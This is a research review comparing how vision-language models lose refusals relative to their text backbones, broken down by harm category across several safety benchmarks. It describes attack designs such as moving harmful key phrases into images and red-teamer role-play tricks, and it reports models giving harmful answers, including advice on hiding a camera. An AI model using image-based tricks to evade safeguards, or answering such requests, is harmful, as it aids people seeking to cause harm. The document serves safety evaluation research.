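| Adding a blank image | +16.0 | +26.7 | +40.0 | +20.7 | +36.7 |
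| Replacing the blank image with the matching picture | +16.0 | +10.7 | +14.7 | +16.0 | +12.7 |

Most of the difference between categories appears at the second step, which adds a blank image. This added 40 points for privacy violation and 16 for animal abuse. Replacing the blank image with a harmful picture then added 10.7 to 16 points in every category, a spread small enough to be due to chance. So in LLaVA-1.5, especially effective pictures do not explain why privacy violation and violence lost the most refusal.

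MiniGPT-v2 shows a similar pattern, but its harmful answers had already risen on text alone, by 14.7 points for violence, 12 for financial crime and none for self-harm. The blank image then added 34.7 points for financial crime and 16 for self-harm. The increase on text alone may be larger for other requests. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* that harmful answers to text rose from 10.4% to 54.4% after they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on LLaVA's data with the unsafe examples removed.

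MiniGPT-4 is the only model in which the matching picture had a larger effect than the blank one, adding 22 points for financial crime and 9.3 for self-harm. Its developers kept the backbone's weights frozen, so none of its refusal loss can come from training that overwrote refusals. Financial crime still lost the most refusal and self-harm the least, so the difference between these categories appears in this backbone even when its weights are unchanged.

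### Seven kinds of content, captioned or pictured

The captioned images of Xu and colleagues allow a second comparison between vision-language models and their backbones, across seven kinds of content. LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT), one of the three vision-language models compared, captioned all 20,531 images. The backbone received only the caption, while the vision-language model received either the caption or the image, always with an instruction to describe the harmful content.

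Li and colleagues added a picture to a request that was already harmful in words, whereas in this design the image replaces those words and the accompanying text is only a request for a description.

Llama-2-7B judged whether each answer was toxic, and the researchers counted every non-toxic answer as a successful defense. They call this refusing, and in practice it must be close to that. With images of alcohol, LLaVA-1.6 defended successfully only 0.25% of the time, so the judge must have counted nearly every description of a drink as toxic.

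Each cell below gives the backbone's refusal rate on captions, then the vision-language model's refusal rate on images. The absolute loss in percentage points and the relative loss follow in brackets.

| Content | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | InstructBLIP | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.5 → 2.0 (50.5; 96%) | 39.5 → 0.8 (38.7; 98%) | 86.4 → 5.7 (80.7; 93%) |
| Knives | 45.9 → 1.2 (44.7; 97%) | 30.8 → 0.2 (30.5; 99%) | 89.0 → 5.4 (83.6; 94%) |
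| Insulting gestures | 43.2 → 0.8 (42.4; 98%) | 30.8 → 0.6 (30.2; 98%) | 78.7 → 5.2 (73.6; 93%) |
| Alcohol | 32.5 → 0.3 (32.3; 99%) | 21.6 → 0.0 (21.6; 100%) | 85.1 → 5.5 (79.6; 94%) |
| Pornography | 27.5 → 1.1 (26.4; 96%) | 18.0 → 1.3 (16.7; 93%) | 73.0 → 4.2 (68.7; 94%) |
| Cigarettes | 22.6 → 0.2 (22.4; 99%) | 15.8 → 0.0 (15.8; 100%) | 83.8 → 4.4 (79.4; 95%) |
| Blood | 12.3 → 0.6 (11.8; 95%) | 8.5 → 0.1 (8.3; 99%) | 35.6 → 1.5 (34.1; 96%) |

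The absolute loss in refusals is largest for guns and knives and smallest for blood, but this order reflects how often the backbone refused in the first place. The vision-language models never refuse more than 5.8% of the time, so each loss nearly equals the backbone's refusal rate. In all three pairs, the seven categories rank the same by loss as by the backbone's refusal rate on captions. Blood lost only 11.8 points in LLaVA-1.6 because its backbone refused to describe blood only 12.3% of the time.

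Relative loss varies little because it exceeds 90% in all 21 cells, and the remaining differences depend on a few refusals per hundred images. Blood has the smallest relative loss in LLaVA-1.6 and the largest in Qwen-VL-Chat.

A second measurement of Qwen-VL-Chat shows that such small differences are unreliable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, repeated the image test on the same seven kinds of content, with GPT-4o as the judge. Their four models, including Qwen-VL-Chat, refused between 0.2% and 6.7% of the time, which confirms that refusal nearly disappears. But Qwen-VL-Chat refused only 0.3% of the time for alcohol and 0.5% for guns, while Xu and colleagues had found 5.5% and 5.7%. When Zhao's image rates are combined with Xu's caption rates, alcohol has the largest relative loss and blood drops from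 first to fifth. Zhao and colleagues have no caption baseline of their own because they tested text with AdvBench's harmful instructions.

In Li's experiment, the backbone of MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4 refused nearly everything, so ranking the categories by lost refusals gives the same order as ranking them by the vision-language models' harmful answers. That order still contains information about the vision-language models, since their results range from 9% to 61%, whereas all the variation in Xu's data comes from the backbones.

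Even a clean ranking of these seven content types would have limited bearing on fraud or violence, because describing a picture is a much milder task than helping with a crime. Qwen's backbone refused 85% of the captions about alcohol, which looks overcautious, so losing some of those refusals may have been an improvement. Of the three models, only LLaVA-1.6 has a listed backbone that is not in doubt.

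### Rankings that hold on both measures

No ranking from Xu's study survives, because one measure copies the backbone and the other is nearly flat. Several of Li's comparisons do hold whether one counts points or shares:

| Comparison | Models where it holds on both measures | Larger than chance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation loses more than self-harm | All six | The four models other than LLaVA-1.5 |
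| Violence loses more than self-harm | All six | The four models other than LLaVA-1.5 |
| Financial crime loses more than self-harm | Both MiniGPTs, Gemini Pro Vision, GPT-4V | All four |
| Financial crime loses more than privacy violation | Both MiniGPTs, Gemini Pro Vision, GPT-4V | MiniGPT-4 only |

The evidence that self-harm ranks low is therefore stronger than the evidence that financial crime ranks high. The order of the three categories above self-harm changes with the model. Animal abuse also usually ranks near the bottom, but it lost the same number of points as self-harm in the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 and ranked second from the top in MiniGPT-4.

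All six models are old, and no newer experiment has repeated the comparison with a backbone by category. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) tested a reasoning model, R1-Onevision, on Li's five categories and found a similar split. Without added defenses, the model gave harmful answers to 90% of violence requests paired with generated pictures, 72% of financial ones and 69% of privacy ones, compared with 49% for self-harm and 46% for animal abuse. Without results from its backbone, we can't tell whether the model lost refusals in the weaker categories or the backbone was already weak there.

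*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against models built on it that can both read and generate images. The backbone gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of 630 harmful text prompts. The rate was 9.7% for Show-o2, about 26% for Tar-7B and 46.3% for Bagel, so the increase varied widely between models built on the same backbone.

Their results by category cover only Bagel, on a different set of requests that paired harmful text with a harmless image. Bagel gave safe answers to 19% of requests about unethical activities, which include serious crimes, 52% of those about privacy, and 62% of those about physical and mental harm, which includes self-harm. Because the backbone was very safe on the text prompts, much of Bagel's weakness is probably a real loss of refusal compared with the backbone, but no one has measured that loss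 for each category.

Some recent models lose little refusal overall, at least on requests that they refuse reliably as text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* compared refusals with and without a harmful picture in ten models. The picture changed the refusal rate by 5 points or less in seven of them. Of the other three, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 11.4 points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also refused less often, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often. The study started with 1,873 requests and kept 472, all of which at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. That selection removed the requests with the weakest refusals, and may have removed most of the difference between harms. The 472 requests span nine categories, but the published results pool them.

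*MMAligner* used no such rule and found larger drops. With images, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of unsafe requests, while the other two open models still refused about half. Those other two models would suit a comparison between categories because their refusal rates are far from both 0% and 100%, but the paper also pools their results across categories.

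## What changes when the harmful part of the request appears only in the image?

When the harmful words move from the text into an image, LLaVA-1.5 gives far more harmful answers about illegal activity and fraud, but only a few more about economic harm. Several newer models also give far more harmful answers about fraud, but they now give relatively few about illegal activity. Most of this evidence comes from one benchmark, MM-SafetyBench. Its baseline is the vision-language model without an image, so it doesn't measure how much refusal the language backbone had already lost in training.

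### How the benchmark hides the request

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the text always contained the whole harmful request, and the picture was added to it. For MM-SafetyBench, Liu and colleagues took the harmful words out of the text. They had GPT-4 write questions for 13 scenarios, their term for harm categories, based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. After they removed duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered properly, 1,680 questions remained. They reworded each question to refer to an image instead of naming the subject. Each question comes with three images (a generated picture of the subject, the key phrase in writing, and both together), which makes 5,040 pairs of image and text.

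GPT-4 also judged the answers. Three engineers reviewed answers and found GPT-4's judgments about as good as their own, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. The choice of questions also depended on GPT-4, so the benchmark leans toward requests that GPT-4 declines, whether or not Vicuna declined them.

### Results for LLaVA-1.5

The table compares the share of unsafe answers without an image to the share when the key phrase is written in the image. The changes are in percentage points.

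| Scenario | Questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Change | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 97 | 5.3% → 79.4% | +74.1 | 21.3% → 81.4% | +60.2 |
| Fraud | 154 | 9.2% → 72.7% | +63.5 | 11.3% → 75.3% | +64.1 |
| Physical harm | 144 | 13.2% → 60.4% | +47.3 | 17.4% → 59.7% | +42.4 |
| Privacy violation | 139 | 11.3% → 55.4% | +44.1 | 9.9% → 59.7% | +49.9 |
| Malware | 44 | 26.3% → 65.9% | +39.6 | 32.1% → 59.1% | +27.0 |
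| Hate speech | 163 | 3.8% → 39.9% | +36.1 | 4.9% → 47.2% | +42.3 |
| Pornography | 109 | 18.9% → 53.2% | +34.3 | 24.3% → 49.5% | +25.2 |
| Legal opinion | 130 | 79.4% → 94.6% | +15.2 | 85.7% → 95.4% | +9.7 |
| Economic harm | 122 | 3.0% → 14.8% | +11.7 | 4.0% → 16.4% | +12.4 |
| Political lobbying | 153 | 84.3% → 94.8% | +10.5 | 85.1% → 94.8% | +9.7 |
| Health consultation | 109 | 90.9% → 100% | +9.1 | 92.7% → 100% | +7.4 |
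| Financial advice | 167 | 92.2% → 99.4% | +7.2 | 93.2% → 99.4% | +6.2 |
| Government decisions | 149 | 95.4% → 99.3% | +4.0 | 97.4% → 100% | +2.6 |

In the 7B model, illegal activity and fraud rose the most. The next five scenarios, from physical harm to pornography, are too close together to rank, because the 13-point gap between the highest and lowest is within the margin of error of about 15 points.

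In the 13B model, the rate of unsafe answers rose slightly more for fraud than for illegal activity. With the written phrase in the image, both models gave unsafe answers to nearly the same share of illegal activity questions, 79.4% and 81.4%. The 13B model's rise is smaller because it already gave unsafe answers to 21.3% of these questions without an image, four times the 7B model's rate.

The paper reports a rise of 29.95 points for malware in the 13B model, but the correct difference is 26.95 (59.09 − 32.14). Malware still ranks just above pornography after the correction.

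The rises for legal, financial and health advice and for government decisions are small because the models had few safe answers to lose. Without an image, the 7B model already gave unsafe answers to between 79% and 95% of these questions, and the 13B model to between 86% and 97%. As a share of the remaining safe answers, the losses are large. Both models lost all of their safe answers on health consultation, while the 7B model lost 78% of its safe answers on illegal activity. But the health figure is based on only about ten answers.

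The wording of the questions may also matter. Liu and colleagues note that the key phrases in legal, financial and health questions usually aren't harmful in themselves. Moving such a phrase into an image hides little that could have triggered a refusal. The scores are too close to 100% to show whether this made a difference.

Economic harm is different because the 7B model started with safe answers to 97% of the requests and lost only 12% of those answers. In both models, economic harm has the smallest relative loss of the 13 scenarios.

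### When a picture lowers the score

A generated picture without any writing had much less effect than the written phrase. The picture raised the 7B model's average share of unsafe answers from 41.0% to 45.4%, while the phrase raised it to 71.5% and the two together raised it to 72.1%. In three scenarios the picture lowered the share, from 26.3% to 20.5% for malware, from 18.9% to 11.9% for pornography and from 84.3% to 73.9% for political lobbying.

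The most likely reason is that these pictures failed to convey the request. The text no longer names the subject, so the model has to infer it from the picture, and malicious software has no obvious appearance. A picture generated for a pornography question may also be much tamer than the phrase used to generate it. If the model misidentifies the subject, it answers a harmless question and the judge counts the answer as safe.

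Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their other results fit it. When the image spelled out the phrase, the malware score rose to 65.9% with the same reworded text. In the 7B model, the drops for malware and pornography are small enough to be due to chance, and the malware score is based on nine unsafe answers out of 44. The 13B model shows larger drops, though, from 32.1% to 11.4% for malware and from 24.3% to 13.8% for pornography.

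### Problems with the comparison

There are no scores for Vicuna, so these rises measure only the change from LLaVA's own text-only results. They also combine the effects of adding an image and removing the harmful words from the text. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues left the harmful question in the text and added a random, unrelated picture. LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of questions about illegal activity and 2.3% of those about hate speech. These rates are close to the 7B model's scores without an image, which suggests that adding an image alone had little effect. Yet in the test by Liu, Shang and colleagues, harmless pictures raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers by almost 60 points. The two studies used different questions and judges, and neither paper explains why their results differ.

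The scores without an image may also come from a different set of questions. Every score with an image matches a whole number of answers to the questions in its category, such as 77 out of 97 (79.38%) for illegal activity. None of the 26 scores without an image does, though a few come close. With 44 malware questions, 11 unsafe answers would give 25.00% and 12 would give 27.27%, but the paper reports 26.32%. That figure fits 5 out of 19, while the 13B model's 32.14% fits 9 out of 28. The 74-point rise for illegal activity is too large for a different set of questions to explain, but the rise for malware could be off by many points.

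The benchmark's different scoring rules also make the political and professional scenarios hard to compare with the rest. Harmful content counts as unsafe in all of the other eight, which makes comparisons among them fairer. But the fraud and privacy questions often repeat some key phrases, so those scenarios test fewer distinct requests than their totals suggest.

### Repeating the test on the same model

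*VLSBench* (2024) reports a rerun for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the official scoring method and a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini, that gave scores close to the published ones. Some human checks also supported the judge.

A later test of the same model produced a very different order. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) tested it on 313 examples from the benchmark as a baseline for a new defense. The table compares their scores without the defense to the original scores for images that combine a picture and text.

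| Scenario | Liu and colleagues | Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 70% | 69% |
| Privacy violation | 51% | 56% |
| Illegal activity | 77% | 48% |
| Economic harm | 16% | 48% |
| Fraud | 67% | 28% |
| Legal opinion | 97% | 32% |
| Financial advice | 100% | 44% |

Most scenarios in the later test had about 25 examples, so each score has a margin of error of up to 20 points. That margin is too small to explain the change for fraud, economic harm or legal opinion. The judging may have differed. GPT-4 and three human annotators judged the answers, supposedly by the benchmark's own criteria, but the fall from 97% to 32% for legal opinion suggests that they didn't treat a missing disclaimer as harm. That would not explain the change for fraud, which has no disclaimer rule, so the prompts or the sampled questions may have differed too.

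The same study found that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 0.6% of the time. More than half its answers were harmless, but almost none of these were refusals, and some may have been harmless because the model misunderstood the question. The differences between scenarios therefore show how often the model's attempts to answer were harmful. They can't show which scenarios retained the most refusal, because the model almost never refused in any of them.

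### Fraud and privacy in later models

In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four later vision-language models on ten of the scenarios, as a baseline for studying reasoning models. They asked each question as plain text and then with an image combining a picture and writing. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and any answer with a standard refusal phrase scored 0. The table gives the average score for the text version, then for the image version.

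| Scenario | LLaVA built on Llama 3 | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama-3.2-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.15 → 3.77 | 0.05 → 3.66 | 0.04 → 2.48 | 0.10 → 0.76 |
| Fraud | 0.58 → 4.05 | 0.14 → 4.27 | 0.30 → 3.40 | 0.62 → 1.88 |
| Privacy violation | 0.91 → 3.96 | 0.36 → 4.06 | 0.68 → 3.68 | 1.09 → 2.37 |
| Malware | 1.45 → 4.05 | 0.55 → 4.34 | 0.84 → 4.25 | 2.07 → 2.18 |
| Physical harm | 1.92 → 4.22 | 0.79 → 4.22 | 1.21 → 3.83 | 1.76 → 1.96 |
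| Hate speech | 0.50 → 3.15 | 0.05 → 3.29 | 0.28 → 2.73 | 0.73 → 1.66 |
| Pornography | 2.45 → 3.76 | 1.75 → 4.39 | 1.85 → 4.11 | 4.43 → 3.59 |
| Legal opinion | 2.07 → 3.32 | 1.85 → 3.10 | 2.67 → 3.15 | 3.73 → 3.04 |
| Health consultation | 2.64 → 3.85 | 2.25 → 3.88 | 3.27 → 4.18 | 3.63 → 3.84 |
| Financial advice | 4.07 → 3.80 | 3.82 → 4.05 | 4.04 → 4.22 | 4.42 → 4.17 |

Fraud had one of the two largest rises in every model, and privacy violation was always in the top three. Illegal activity had the largest rise only in the LLaVA model. In Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, it had the lowest score of all ten scenarios once the image was present.

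The score for financial advice barely changed in any model because, as in LLaVA-1.5, it was already about 4 out of 5 with plain text. The images affected Llama-3.2-Vision much less than the other three models, and its answers about pornography, legal opinions and financial advice became less harmful with images.

These are average scores, so they can't be converted into refusal rates. An average of 2.5 could mean that half the answers were extremely harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every answer was mildly harmful. The baseline is again the same model given no image.

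### Illegal activity in the Qwen models

In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several models on six scenarios while developing a defense. The table shows how often the models, without that defense, gave harmful answers when the key phrase appeared in writing. The first row repeats the original LLaVA-1.5-7B scores for comparison.

| Model | Illegal activity | Fraud | Malware | Physical harm | Pornography | Hate speech |
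|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79% | 73% | 66% | 60% | 53% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 41% | 50% | 50% | 46% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36% | 62% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8% | 27% | 43% | 44% | 42% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% | 2% | 16% | 15% | 14% | 4% |

LLaVA-1.6-7B kept roughly the same order as before, with illegal activity and fraud at 73%, malware at 70%, hate speech at 60% and pornography at 51%. In the Qwen models, illegal activity moved from the top of the list to the bottom or near it. Fraud stayed high in Qwen2-VL but fell to about 2% in Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL was weakest on malware, physical harm and pornography.

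The type of image also affects how the categories rank. When Qwen2-VL received an image combining a picture with the written phrase, its score for illegal activity nearly doubled to 71%, the third highest of the six categories. With the same type of image, illegal activity still had the lowest score in Qwen2.5-VL (31%) and Qwen3-VL (3%).

This study gives no text-only scores for these models, so the table doesn't measure refusal loss. Fang's results provide part of the missing text-only baseline for Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Both models gave almost entirely harmless answers to plain-text requests about illegal activity, so their harmful answers with images are a loss compared with the same model without an image.

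The paper's description of its setup leaves some doubt about the scores. An appendix states that all the models received a long safety instruction that lists illegal activities, fraud, weapons, sexual content and hate among the topics to refuse. Such instructions can have a large effect. In a small version of MM-SafetyBench, Liu and colleagues cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 77% to 16% by adding one sentence telling it to refuse harmful questions. If the Qwen models received the long instruction, their low scores partly reflect how well they follow instructions. However, Fang's results show a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL, which makes it less likely that the instruction alone moved illegal activity down the ranking.

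The published scores for four competing defenses are also suspicious. Each defense's score equals the undefended score multiplied by a number that is the same in every scenario, such as 0.9 for one defense and 0.3 for another. Separate tests would almost never produce this pattern. The undefended scores look more credible, because nearly all of them correspond to whole numbers of answers.

Qwen3-VL's low scores may not carry over to other kinds of requests. MM-SafetyBench has been public since 2023, and most of its questions use the same sentence pattern to refer to the image. *VLSBench* reports that safety training with images worked better on this benchmark than safety training on text alone, and attributes this to the shared pattern. A model could therefore learn to refuse the pattern without becoming much better at recognizing harm in images. When Wang, Chen and colleagues used jailbreak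 templates on another benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave harmful answers to 48–57% of requests, depending on the image.

### Economic harm in DeepSeek-VL2

The low score for economic harm in the original test did not recur in DeepSeek-VL2. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that this model answered written phrases unsafely most often when they concerned economic harm (40%) and fraud (38%). The study mixed questions from MM-SafetyBench and another benchmark, so the 40% can't be compared directly with LLaVA's 15%. Still, economic harm also scored 48% in the later test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which makes it doubtful that vision-language models are especially safe on this topic.

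DeepSeek-VL2's scores were much lower when the pictures conveyed the harm without any writing. Government decisions, health consultation and legal opinion were among the highest, at only 4% to 6%. But the model often responded with repeated characters or stray words, which the judge counted as safe, so Ying and colleagues warn that these low scores don't reflect how safe the model is.

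## Do other benchmarks agree on which harms are refused least?

Newer benchmarks disagree about which harms vision-language models refuse least. Privacy is one of the weakest categories in a 2026 test of assistants for smart glasses and the strongest in another 2026 benchmark. Much of the disagreement arises because tests use the same category name for very different requests.

Three of the four benchmarks described here include a text version of each request, so they can show whether an image makes a model less safe. Because all three tested both versions on the finished vision-language model, they measure only the refusal loss that comes from the image (T − I), not the loss from training.

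### Everyday photographs

Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote the 400 requests in *MSTS* by hand, each combining a short sentence with an ordinary photograph. The danger is clear only from the two together, as when a user asks "Should I drink all of this?" with a photograph of bleach. For the text version, the researchers named the object in the sentence, so "Should I cut this?" with a photograph of an arm became "Should I cut my arm?"

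Two models were given the text versions, and people labeled every answer. MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open model, gave 10 unsafe answers to the text versions (2.5%) and 29 with photographs (7.3%), a larger gap than chance would usually produce. It answered yes to "Should I hang them?" when shown a photograph of a person, but no when the question named the person in words. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 1% of the time in both versions.

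The researchers separated answers that recognized the danger from answers that were safe by accident, for example because the model misread the photograph. GPT-4o recognized the danger and responded safely in 98.5% of the text versions and 93.4% of the photograph versions. The difference consisted of misunderstandings, which did not raise the rate of unsafe answers. For MiniCPM-V 2.6, the share of answers that recognized the danger and were safe fell from 95% to 84%.

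Accidental safety also makes models hard to compare. Qwen2-VL gave unsafe answers to the photograph versions exactly as often as MiniCPM-V 2.6, but 53% of its answers were safe by accident, compared with 9% for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Röttger and colleagues expect such a model to give more unsafe answers if it understood images better.

The 400 requests cover 40 hazard categories, from murder and theft to eating disorders, but the published results pool them. Each category has ten requests, and MiniCPM-V 2.6 gave 29 unsafe answers in total, so a ranking of the categories for that model would be mostly noise. The categories also form five broader groups of 50 to 140 requests, which could support a rough ranking for the least safe model, xGen-MM, which gave 56 unsafe answers.

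Among the failures the paper describes, GPT-4o gave advice on selling illegal knives and, in the text version, on growing magic mushrooms. The only unsafe answer from Gemini 1.5 Pro was about growing peyote, a cactus that contains a hallucinogen. The open models' failures also included encouraging suicide and self-harm. These examples suggest that the commercial models' few failures involved illegal goods, but there are too few examples to establish a pattern.

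### Deliberate attacks on eight models

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), the text versions of attacks succeeded slightly more often than the image versions. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who specialize in finding ways past a model's safeguards, wrote 363 pairs of requests, using tricks such as role play and orders not to refuse. The researchers tested four models and their successors, and human raters scored each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

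| Model | Attack success, text version | Attack success, image version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 61% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 47% |
| Qwen Omni | 33% | 35% |
| All models | 35% | 31% |

The overall gap depends on GPT-4o. Across the other seven models, the text and image versions both average 35%. The GPT-4o result is doubtful because the paper's main text gives different rates, about 4% for text and 7% with images, which reverse the direction of the gap.

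The design also limited how much an image could matter. In 211 of the 363 image requests, the harmful words were in the text and the image was harmless. Only 63 relied on a harmful image with harmless text. The image and text versions of some requests may also not be equivalent. In one example from the red teamers' instructions, the image version showed a drug, while the text version mentioned only "some kind of medical product".

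The requests fall into three categories: illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. The paper analyzes flat refusals, such as "I can't help with that", by category, but doesn't give attack success rates by category. After accounting for the model and the type of attack, the odds of a flat refusal were about 3.4 times as high for illegal activity as for disinformation. For unethical behavior they were 1.4 times as high as for disinformation, a difference that chance could explain.

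Flat refusals accounted for 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5. The share of ratings indicating any harm rose from 19% to 27%, but the share of "very" or "extremely" harmful ratings fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. This fits OpenAI's account of training GPT-5 to give safe, limited answers instead of refusing. But different groups rated the two models, which may explain some of the change.

### Unsafe requests and judgments by appearance

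*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides text and image scores for three kinds of request. The first is 1,087 unsafe requests of 27 types, most of which look harmless until the model combines the words with the image. In one, a user shows two household products and asks whether to mix them in a sprayer. The second is 378 requests to judge people by their looks, such as which of two people a landlord should accept as a tenant. The third is 296 harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the table below leaves out because they measure needless refusals. The benchmark's 61 types also include questions that test whether a model misdescribes an image, but these have no text version.

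For the text version, Gemini merged the image and the question into one sentence. GPT-5-Nano judged the answers. An answer to an unsafe request counts as safe if the model refuses, gives a warning or offers a safe alternative. An answer to a request to judge people by appearance counts as safe if the model declines or explains that appearance isn't enough to judge by. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to the text version, then to the image version, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

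| Model | Unsafe requests | Judging people by appearance |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.8 → 38.9 (−8.9) | 26.4 → 4.5 (−21.9) |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 50.0 → 36.2 (−13.8) | 24.7 → 8.2 (−16.5) |
| MiniCPM-4.5 | 40.2 → 44.9 (+4.7) | 10.9 → 6.9 (−4.0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7 → 46.4 (−9.3) | 51.7 → 38.5 (−13.2) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.5 → 47.9 (−8.6) | 39.2 → 44.4 (+5.2) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8 → 56.8 (−7.0) | 45.3 → 42.9 (−2.4) |
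| InternVL3-8B | 54.6 → 43.0 (−11.6) | 34.8 → 47.2 (+12.4) |
| InternVL3-14B | 58.5 → 49.8 (−8.7) | 49.9 → 54.5 (+4.6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.5 → 70.3 (−0.2) | 48.1 → 34.8 (−13.3) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.4 → 61.2 (−1.2) | 39.6 → 23.1 (−16.5) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 66.4 → 58.9 (−7.5) | 47.9 → 13.6 (−34.3) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning version | 64.3 → 56.4 (−7.9) | 42.6 → 12.5 (−30.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 → 54.9 (−8.3) | 47.9 → 18.9 (−29.0) |

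With the image, average scores fell more on judgments by appearance (12 points, or 31% of the average text score) than on unsafe requests (7 points, or 12%). However, three models became more careful about judgments by appearance when they could see the people.

Some of the appearance scores are uncertain. For Gemma-3-4B with images, the paper reports 22.8% in its main results but 44.4% in its comparison with text. Using the lower figure would change the model's 5-point gain to a 16-point loss.

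The unsafe requests have two problems that could exaggerate the effect of the image. The merged sentence names what the picture shows, so a model can fail the image version because it doesn't recognize, say, a bottle of bleach. The researchers also tested the requests they adapted from existing datasets, about half of the total, with images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and kept only those that drew unsafe or questionable answers. This makes that model's image score look worse relative to its text score, and may do the same for similar models.

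Even when the unsafe requests were text only, the models answered just 40% to 71% of them safely. For most models, this text-only failure rate is much larger than the increase caused by adding an image.

Liu, Shi and colleagues also sort the unsafe requests by how a model can fail. Averaged over 16 models, the share of safe responses when images were included was 40% for requests where the model might directly help with harm, 60% for hazards it might overlook, and 70% for private information it might expose. The share was highest for privacy in 13 models.

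The paper reports how the image changed these scores for a few models. On privacy, the image made InternVL3-8B safer by 28.6 points, Llama 3.2 by 21.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B by 16.6. But the samples are small. Most privacy scores match whole numbers of answers out of 42, so the gain for InternVL3-8B amounts to about 12 answers.

The paper describes a similar gain on direct help with harm, including 26.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, but its figures show that not every model gained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.3 points overall but only 2.7 on overlooked hazards. Given the relative sizes of the three groups, which can be worked out from the averages, it must have lost at least 16 points on direct help with harm.

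### Questions about what the user sees

*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests models as assistants for smart glasses. Its benchmark, STOU, pairs 2,902 harmful questions with short first-person videos of daily life. STOU has no version without the videos, so it can rank harms by how often models answer unsafely, but it can't show whether adding video makes models refuse less often.

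The rate of unsafe answers to spoken questions, with answers given in writing, ranged from 16% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to 87% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Most models did worse than their own average on privacy and psychological harm, and better on physical and financial harm. MiniCPM-o 4.5 answered unsafely 68% of the time for physical harm, 75% for financial harm, 84% for privacy and 86% for psychological harm. Gemini 3 Flash varied more across categories, from 30% for physical harm to 75% for psychological harm. Rates for sexual and societal harm were usually close to each model's average.

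These results by type cover only spoken questions about video, so the order could differ for typed questions or still images. Speech probably matters little for the stronger models. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model what the user intended and who might be harmed. Gemini 3 Flash gave a correct account for 72% of typed questions and 71% of spoken ones. VITA-1.5, a weaker model, dropped from 26% for typed questions to 14% for spoken ones.

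The same test shows that models often answer privacy requests even though they recognize the harm. Gemini 3 Flash correctly explained the harm in 86% of privacy requests, its highest rate for any type of harm. But when a user asked for help secretly recording someone, it identified the harm and then suggested hiding the camera among potted plants. The rate for psychological harm was lower, at 58%, so failures there may come partly from not recognizing the harm. Across all models, the refusal rate was 50% for requests the model understood and 24% for the rest.

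Han and colleagues also sorted the requests by who would be harmed. In six of the nine models that gave written answers to spoken questions, requests that endangered the user got more unsafe answers than requests that endangered someone visible in the video. For Gemma 4 E4B, the rates were 63% and 51%. Models were also worst at recognizing harm to the user, and most often judged those requests harmless. The researchers suggest that models may treat such risks as a personal choice.

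### Where each harm ranks

The next table compares these results with two earlier tests, MM-SafetyBench and the 2024 experiment that added matching pictures to harmful requests. The category in first place had the least safe answers with an image or video, but not necessarily the largest loss of refusals.

| Harm | Matching pictures, six models | MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-VL | CSR-Bench, average of 16 models | STOU, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
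|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 1st to 3rd of 5 (financial crime) | 1st of 8 | 7th of 7 | – | 6th of 6 (financial harm) |
| Violence | 1st to 3rd of 5 | 4th of 8 (physical harm) | 3rd of 7 (physical harm) | – | 4th of 6 (physical harm) |
| Hate | – | 7th of 8 | 6th of 7 | 1st of 4 (judging by appearance) | 1st of 6 (societal harm) |
| Self-harm | 5th of 5 | – | – | – | – |
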